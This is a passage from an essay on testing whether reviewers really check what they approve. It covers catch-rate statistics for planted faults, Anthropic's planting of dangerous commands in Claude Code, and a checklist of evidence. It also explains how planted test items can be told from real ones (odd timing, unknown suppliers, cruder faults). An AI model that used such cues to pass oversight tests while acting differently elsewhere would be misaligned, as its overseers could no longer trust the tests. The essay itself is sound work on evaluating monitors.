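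Outcomes provide little evidence about refusals, because nobody learns what a refused search would have found. When harm is rare, evidence about approvals also builds up slowly. In the running example, a reviewer who approves everything sees 3 in 100 proposals go wrong, and one who catches two of those three sees 1 in 98 approved proposals go wrong. It would take several hundred outcomes to tell these two reviewers apart with much confidence.

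### Planting faults

A more direct test is to slip in proposals with known faults and count how many the reviewer refuses, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code. If a reviewer catches each planted fault with probability *c*, independently of the others, all 20 of 20 get past her with probability

(1 − *c*)²⁰.

This falls to 5% when *c* is 0.139, so if all 20 pass, her catch rate is below about 14% with 95% confidence. In the running example, her review would then add at most about 4 of the 30 points that a perfect reviewer could add. If all the plants pass, the upper limit on her catch rate is 45% with 5 plants and 5% with 60. If she catches 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is about 27% to 73%.

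The limit applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. If all 20 planted faults are versions of the same trick, she may miss them all for the same reason and still catch other faults. The test also needs sound proposals mixed in, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted fault.

Reviewers can learn to spot the plants. An invented proposal may come at an odd hour, use a supplier nobody has heard of or contain a cruder fault than a real one would. The reviewer then scores well on plants without getting any better at catching real faults. Whoever runs the test can guard against this by reusing real faults from old proposals, reworded, and by asking a colleague to pick out the plants from a pile of real and invented proposals. If the colleague can, the reviewer probably can too.

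Reviewers who know about the plants may also pay more attention. In the running example, with an attention penalty of λ = 6, a reviewer approves everything unread because fewer than 3.45 proposals in 100 are harmful. Suppose one proposal in 200 is a plant, and approving a plant is as bad for her as approving a real harmful proposal. The harmful share then rises to almost 3.5 in 100, which makes paying attention worthwhile. Her reviewing improves, but the test no longer measures how she worked before the plants. Collecting 20 results at that rate also takes 4,000 proposals.

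If a planted fault is approved, somebody has to make sure it does no harm, as Anthropic did by never running the dangerous commands it planted. A court would have to arrange the test itself, since an officer who swore to a false affidavit on his own initiative would be committing a crime. Planting faults in a merger agreement is hardly practical. A company's chairman could have an error put into a routine budget paper instead, but directors who found out might trust the next paper less.

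### A checklist

Timing data are the easiest to collect if software already records them, so it makes sense to start there and reread the approvals that look too quick. A minimum reading time would spoil this evidence, because reviewers could leave the file open and do something else.

| Question to ask | How the answer can mislead | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Does she spend longer on longer and harder proposals? | The clock runs while she does other things, and familiar text takes less time | Little, if software records the times |
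| Do reviewers with similar proposals approve similar shares? | Proposers seek out lenient reviewers, and small numbers vary by chance | Random assignment and many decisions per reviewer |
| Do her objections change proposals before she approves them? | Proposers ask for too much at first, and some changes are cosmetic | Keeping every draft, including refused ones |
| Does a second reader, who doesn't know her decision, agree with it? | Both may miss the same faults | The second reader's time |
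| Do the proposals she approves turn out well? | Good proposers get good results even if nobody reads their proposals | A long wait, and no results for refused proposals |
| Does she refuse planted faults and approve sound proposals? | She may recognise the plants, and they may not resemble real faults | Preparing realistic plants and stopping them after approval |
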